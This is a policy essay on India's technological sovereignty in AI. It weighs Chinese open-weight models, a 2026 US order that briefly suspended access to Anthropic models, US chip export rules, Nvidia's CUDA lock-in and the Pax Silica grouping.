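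After a ban, Indian firms could keep using the models they already have, but those models would become outdated. Kotasthane and his co-authors suggest that other labs might take 12 to 18 months to match a restricted Chinese model in a bad case, and much less in a good one. A company that uses AI to answer customers' emails could tolerate that delay, but a team defending a bank against attackers with newer models might not.

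Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, raises a different objection, that China gives away the weights to sell everything around them and "own the dependency". Kotasthane answers that a user can download a Chinese model and run it on other hardware without dealing with any Chinese company. He is right, provided the user has the compute. A start-up that runs Alibaba's model on Alibaba's cloud because it is cheapest there is dependent in the way Sharma describes. India could reduce that risk by making it easy to run Chinese models on machines in India, which would also put the Mission's idle GPUs to use.

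### The American order of June 2026

American models proved less dependable than Chinese ones that summer. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, but its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter ordering the suspension.

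The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and replied that the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government then let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

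The timing was awkward for India because it had been among the first countries to get wider access to Mythos earlier that month, as Jaishankar and Bean noted in *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* asked whether Indian companies would still trust a supplier whose best models could become unavailable overnight. Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, told Indians not to confuse access with ownership, Business Today (2026) reported. His co-founder Vivek Raghavan said in November that India risks becoming a "digital colony" because it exports data and imports intelligence, much as it once exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth, according to Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026). Both men have a commercial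 interest in this argument because Sarvam sells home-grown models.

Kotasthane did not discuss the order in his July post, nor did he and his co-authors in August. He had already written in April that American technology was the best available but that access to it was unreliable, and had urged India to negotiate for models "on predictable terms". The order supports his point about reliability. But it weakens the case for negotiated guarantees, because it covered the citizens of every foreign country, including America's closest allies.

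It probably doesn't show that he asks for too little sovereignty for ordinary commercial use. During those 18 days an Indian firm could still use Anthropic's older models, those of other American companies, or a downloaded Chinese one. A firm that had followed his advice and kept several suppliers would have lost some quality and a few days' work. Owning a weaker model also protects against a complete loss of service. Sarvam's could have kept a service running, though it was no substitute for Fable 5 at the hardest tasks.

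A longer and broader order would be a harder test. If Washington cut India off from every leading American model during a quarrel, India would fall back on Chinese weights, but Beijing might restrict those at the same time for its own reasons. Pluralism protects much better against separate failures than simultaneous ones. It would be sensible for the government to store tested copies of the best open models on Indian machines in advance, which would cost little compared with training a new model.

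### Bhandari's case for building

In *Build, Not Buy*, Bhandari (2026), a fellow at Carnegie India, makes the strongest case against a strategy like Kotasthane's, though without naming him. He thinks Indian policy rests on an unexamined assumption that the country will always be able to buy chips, use foreign models and build applications on top. His examples include the June order and Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 to about forty organisations, none of them Indian. He also warns that large AI companies could bundle their models with their own apps, which would hurt the Indian developers who depend on those models.

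That last point is the most troublesome for Kotasthane, who calls applications India's strongest layer. Tata Consultancy Services has agreed to provide Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 of its employees and to build products on it for clients. If Anthropic sold the same services directly, TCS would be competing with its own supplier. Model pluralism would let TCS switch to another model, but that would help less if all the leading suppliers also sold these services directly.

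Kotasthane, however, expects interruptions and wants several suppliers because of them, so he does not make the assumption that Bhandari attacks. Bhandari wants India to find something the world's AI industry will need, rather than build everything itself. His model is ASML, the Dutch company that spent years on a chipmaking technology others thought too difficult and is now its only supplier. For India, he suggests advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely together so that data moves between them faster.

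The two men therefore disagree mainly about what makes a country safe. Kotasthane wants India to have enough alternatives that no supplier can coerce it, whereas Bhandari wants suppliers to need India as much as India needs them. Bhandari's approach would protect India better if it worked, because a government hesitates to cut off a country that can retaliate, but it would take a long time. ASML's research consortium dates from 1998, and the first machines went into mass production about two decades later. Bhandari says that India's semiconductor mission has "delivered", yet by Kotasthane's account the country's first large commercial chip factory will not open until late 2028 and will need another year or two to improve its yield.

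Packaging also wouldn't give India a model to use when access fails. Bhandari's passing remark about institutions may be more useful for that than his main proposal. He thinks India might have got Mythos earlier with a safety institute, a system for testing models and better security in its companies. India could set these up in a few years, and it would need the same testers to decide which foreign base models its armed forces can trust.

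## Dependence on American chips and Nvidia's software

Even a trusted model needs hardware to run on, and nearly all of India's AI machines contain American chips. An Indian cloud firm owns the GPUs in its data centre, and foreign officials cannot physically remove them. But Nvidia designed most of these GPUs, TSMC made them in Taiwan, and they are of little use without Nvidia's software. The United States also claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, under its foreign direct product rule. India therefore needs American consent to import more chips and sometimes to use the ones it already has in particular ways.

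### The cap that never took effect

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could import. According to Kotasthane, the rule would have capped India at 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027. An H100-equivalent is a unit of processing power, so a faster chip uses up more of the allowance.

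Two of his colleagues, Ashwin Prasad Rao and Satya Sahu, asked in Technopolitik that month whether the rule really limited India to 50,000 GPUs. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s would not have counted towards the cap, and companies that passed American security checks could have bought far more.

The cap would have counted chips by their performance relative to Nvidia's H100, so it can't be compared directly with the IndiaAI Mission's pool of just over 38,000 GPUs, even though that number is smaller. Many chips in the pool are weaker than an H100 and would have counted for less, and chips that were in India before 2025 would have been exempt. But Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's rated performance, so the 25,000 mostly B200 chips that the ministry planned to add would have counted as up to 57,000 H100s, more than the whole allowance. Private buyers would have drawn on the same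 allowance. The cap would probably have delayed the Mission's expansion but not its first purchases.

Kotasthane writes that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. The administration only announced then that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most of the rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

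### The rule that applies now

The formal repeal came with a new rule, aimed mainly at China, that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule would hurt Chinese companies that train their models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand.

The rule restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where American officials fear that buyers will pass chips on to China. India is not one of the five, and the United States removed it from the last of the older groups in 2011. An ordinary sale to an Indian cloud firm should therefore need no licence, which leaves India better off than it would have been under the cap.

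Another part of the rule applies in every country, including India. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Yotta, which offered the Mission 8,192 H100s, would cross it by renting less than a tenth of them to Chinese firms.

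The obligation also continues after the sale. An Indian company that bought GPUs for local customers would need American permission to later take on large Chinese ones. Few Indian cloud firms are likely to have such customers, so the immediate effect is small. But the American government now regulates whom an Indian company may serve from India with chips it has bought.

Kotasthane's remark in April that no replacement was final is now out of date, but his complaint about volatility still applies. The new rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027 and may change again. BIS (2026), the American export-control agency, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which leaves a foreign negotiator unsure whom to bargain with.

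His favourite example of volatility is the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy the export rules on China. Washington banned it anyway in April 2025, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion in unsold stock, and allowed it again in July. In his part of *#342 Quick-fire* (2026), an edition of their joint newsletter, he counts four reversals on the H20 in three years. In his own paper he records only two, plus a later decision to let China buy the stronger H200, but even two reversals in three months make it hard to plan a data centre.

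### Five layers, and India's place in each

Kotasthane assesses India's position in AI using a scheme from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who describes AI as a cake with five layers. Huang uses the scheme to argue that Washington should let Nvidia sell to China, because blocking one layer doesn't stop a country that is strong in the others.

| Layer | India's position, in his view | Main reasons |
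|---|---|---|
| Energy | Constrained | Very low consumption per person; regulation that slows new supply |
| Chips | Designs them but owns few designs | Design centres of nearly all the 25 largest chip-design firms; one commercial factory and eight assembly and test plants under construction |
| Infrastructure | Small | About 1.5 gigawatts of data centres; heat, water shortages, delays over land |
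| Models | An early capability | Sarvam's models, and a wide choice of foreign ones |
| Applications | Strongest | Three decades of IT services and a huge home market |

Kotasthane calls India a consumer-integrator because it is strong in applications but dependent on others for the layers beneath them, and he doesn't regard that as a weakness in itself. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, has similarly promoted India as the world capital of AI uses, though Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) argued that the American access order of June had strengthened the opposing camp.

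His assessment of energy is the least convincing. Consumption per person is a poor guide to whether a data centre can get power. India has more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity, and its data centres amount to about 0.3% of that. The regulations he mentions are a better explanation, since they determine whether a company can buy reliable power at a sensible price. The infrastructure layer may also be changing faster than he allowed for in April, given the data-centre boom that Rhodium has since described, but all of the new capacity will need imported chips.

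The chip layer best illustrates a distinction Kotasthane takes from *When the Chips Are Down*, between access to a supply and ownership of a capability. A country with access can buy a product and use it well, while one with ownership can also make it, change it and keep making it after a dispute with the supplier. About a fifth of the world's chip designers are Indian, but they mostly work for foreign firms, which own the resulting designs. When the government set up its subsidy for chip design, it put the combined revenue of domestic design companies at under ₹150 crore a year, or roughly $17 million.

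Kotasthane therefore wants India to be wary of endorsing American controls on GPU sales to China. If Nvidia sells there, he argues, the revenue pays for research and gives the company a reason to keep selling. If Washington forbids the sales, China builds its own chips, which eventually take customers from Nvidia. He thinks India gets free Chinese models either way, but under a ban it has to buy its chips from a weaker Nvidia with less commercial reason to offer good terms.

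Kotasthane's argument doesn't account for scarcity. When Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, selling more GPUs to China leaves fewer for India. A supplier with fewer customers might also treat the remaining ones better. His broader point that India is safer with several competing suppliers doesn't depend on how well Nvidia does.

### How CUDA holds its users

Nvidia's hold on its customers comes from software as much as from chips. Developers usually write a model in Python with a framework such as PyTorch. The framework breaks the model into standard operations, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and runs each one with a short program called a kernel. On Nvidia hardware, most kernels come from the libraries of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Nvidia's engineers have tuned them for each generation of chip. To run a CUDA kernel on an AMD chip, somebody has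 to translate it and then tune it again to make it fast.

The tuning matters because users pay by the hour. Suppose an H100 rents for ₹149 an hour and a rival chip for 30% less, about ₹104. If poorly tuned software makes the rival run at 60% of the H100's speed, work that takes the H100 an hour would cost about ₹174 on the rival, not counting any payment for moving the code.

Indian engineers rely heavily on Nvidia's CUDA. Kotasthane points out that their command of it makes them employable anywhere, so each of them has good reason to keep using it, even though this puts the country in a bad position. He proposes funding open-source middleware, software that sits between the frameworks and the chips and lets a developer change one without rewriting the other. If five frameworks each had to support six kinds of chip directly, programmers would need to build and maintain thirty connections.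 With a common format in the middle, they would need eleven.

He names three existing projects. Apache TVM takes a finished model and generates code for a particular chip, trying many versions to find a fast one. MLIR, part of the LLVM family of programming tools, is a toolkit for building compilers that lets the maker of a new chip reuse most of the work and write only the last stage. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime runs models saved in a shared format on whatever hardware is present. ONNX Runtime is most useful for inference. Frontier training is much harder to move to other hardware because the chips constantly exchange data.

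In his interview with Subtext by Zerodha, Kotasthane called CUDA "the real moat NVIDIA has". Because Indians had contributed a great deal to software in Python, one level up, he asked whether India could finance the communities building alternatives to CUDA. He called these alternatives "firmware", but the paper's term for them, "middleware", is more accurate, since firmware normally means software stored inside a device. He also suggested an open design for simple inference chips, modelled on RISC-V, the free instruction set that competes with ARM's.

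### Could a little Indian money loosen it?

All three of his examples are several years old, and companies as rich as Microsoft and Google have backed such work. AMD and Intel have also spent heavily on their own alternatives to CUDA, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason CUDA survives.

Kotasthane attributes the dependence on Nvidia to network effects and switching costs. Programmers write for the chips that most people have, and buyers choose the chips that most programs support. Nvidia also designs its chips and software together, so outsiders start tuning for a new generation after Nvidia has finished. Each of its rivals would rather promote its own software than improve a common layer that also helps the others. Google has largely escaped CUDA by designing its own chips and writing the software for them, but few organisations could do the same.

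Public money might help with that last problem, since nobody owns the common layer and everyone can use it. This is close to the textbook case for state funding that Reddy applied to the GPU pool. About 1% of the Mission's budget, ₹100 crore, would pay 200 engineers ₹5 million each for a year. They could make sure that Sarvam's models and the government's language tools run well on several makers' chips, and keep them running as the chips change, but they would not displace CUDA from frontier training. The Mission's panel already lists some AMD and Intel hardware on which they could try this.

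Successful middleware would reduce India's dependence on Nvidia more than its dependence on the American government. Kotasthane warns that reliance on CUDA leaves India vulnerable to one company's plans and "a single government's export policies". But AMD, Intel and Google are also American, and the same export rules cover their advanced chips. He rules out Huawei's chips on security grounds. Middleware would give India a better price and some protection if Nvidia ran short, but it wouldn't protect India against a general American ban.

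The common layer would help more if India had its own chips, so his other request to the Mission, support for Indian accelerators, complements this one. A start-up could make its new chip work with the common layer instead of persuading every programmer to learn its tools. A foreign factory using American technology would still have to make any advanced chip. The November rule also makes it harder for factories and packaging plants to treat advanced chips from unapproved designers as exempt from the controls, depending on where the designer is based.

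### Pax Silica and the promise of compute

India will need American permission for some time, so Kotasthane wants it to bargain for better terms through Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. Some commentators took India's absence from the grouping's first summit, in Washington in December 2025, as proof that India didn't matter in semiconductors. Kotasthane and Tannmay Kumarr Baid disagreed in *Inside the Tent*, published in India's World in January 2026, after the American envoy, Sergio Gor, had invited India to join. They argued that the grouping could not exclude a country where so much of the intellectual work on chips is done.

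India signed the Pax Silica on the last day of the AI Impact Summit that February (Bhandari, *India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026). Three days later, an analyst in Takshashila Institution's *India Formally Joins the Pax Silica* (2026) thought that membership could bring preferential access to compute, but found the plans "light on executable policy". In April, Kotasthane made the same complaint more specifically, saying that membership does not guarantee any particular volume of chips at any particular price. He wants India to negotiate for both, along with commitments on cloud capacity and models.

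Such bargaining can win access to more chips. Under the Diffusion rule, a government that signed a security agreement with Washington could have doubled its cap to 100,000 chips. But Washington might expect political concessions in return. Desai (2026), in *India Must Remain Strategically Autonomous in the Pax Silica Framework*, describes India's entry into Pax Silica as a move from "cautious equidistance to selective technological alignment". If Washington asked its partners to shun Chinese open-weight models, India would have to choose between two of Kotasthane's recommendations, because he also tells it to resist any coalition that restricts such models.

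The more serious objection is that a state can withdraw what it has promised. NDTV's opinion piece *India's Exclusion From US' Pax Silica Club Isn't A Snub*, written before India joined, warned that such coalitions protect insiders first in a crisis. Singapore joined Pax Silica at the first summit, two months before India, yet in November 2026 it was among the five countries for which Washington introduced new licence requirements.

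Kotasthane asks for commitments on cloud capacity, which are quicker to arrange than chip deliveries but easier to revoke. An American cloud company can close an account within hours, whereas chips already delivered to India will keep working after a dispute. Early delivery of chips would therefore be safer, though it would mean owning hardware that ages.

A promise is also more likely to be kept if breaking it hurts the other side. In the Subtext by Zerodha interview, Kotasthane described four meanings of technological sovereignty: making everything at home, having basic abilities throughout the supply chain, being able to innovate, and dominating one segment so thoroughly that others "don't mess with us". He preferred the last for India, with chip design as the candidate. That view is closer to Bhandari's than the one in Kotasthane's April paper. Open middleware doesn't help India dominate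 a segment, since anyone may copy it.

Design talent is probably not a chokepoint, meaning a stage of production that one country can close to others. Foreign firms could not quickly replace their engineers in Bengaluru, but India could hardly stop those engineers from working without harming itself first. Kotasthane also holds that such leverage loses value once a country uses it, because the victims start looking for substitutes. He returned to the subject with Reddy in "Narratives and Chokepoints in AI Geopolitics", which the Takshashila Institution published on 13 October 2026.

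Soumitra Dutta, director of the Portulans Institute, would have India rely less on American assurances. In work listed on the think tank Bruegel's page *Soumitra Dutta*, he argues that India's best defence against a cut-off is a coalition it should help to lead, and proposes that states other than the US and China share compute. Members could lend one another capacity if Washington cut off only some of them. But unless they also made their own advanced chips, they would still be sharing machines bought from American companies.
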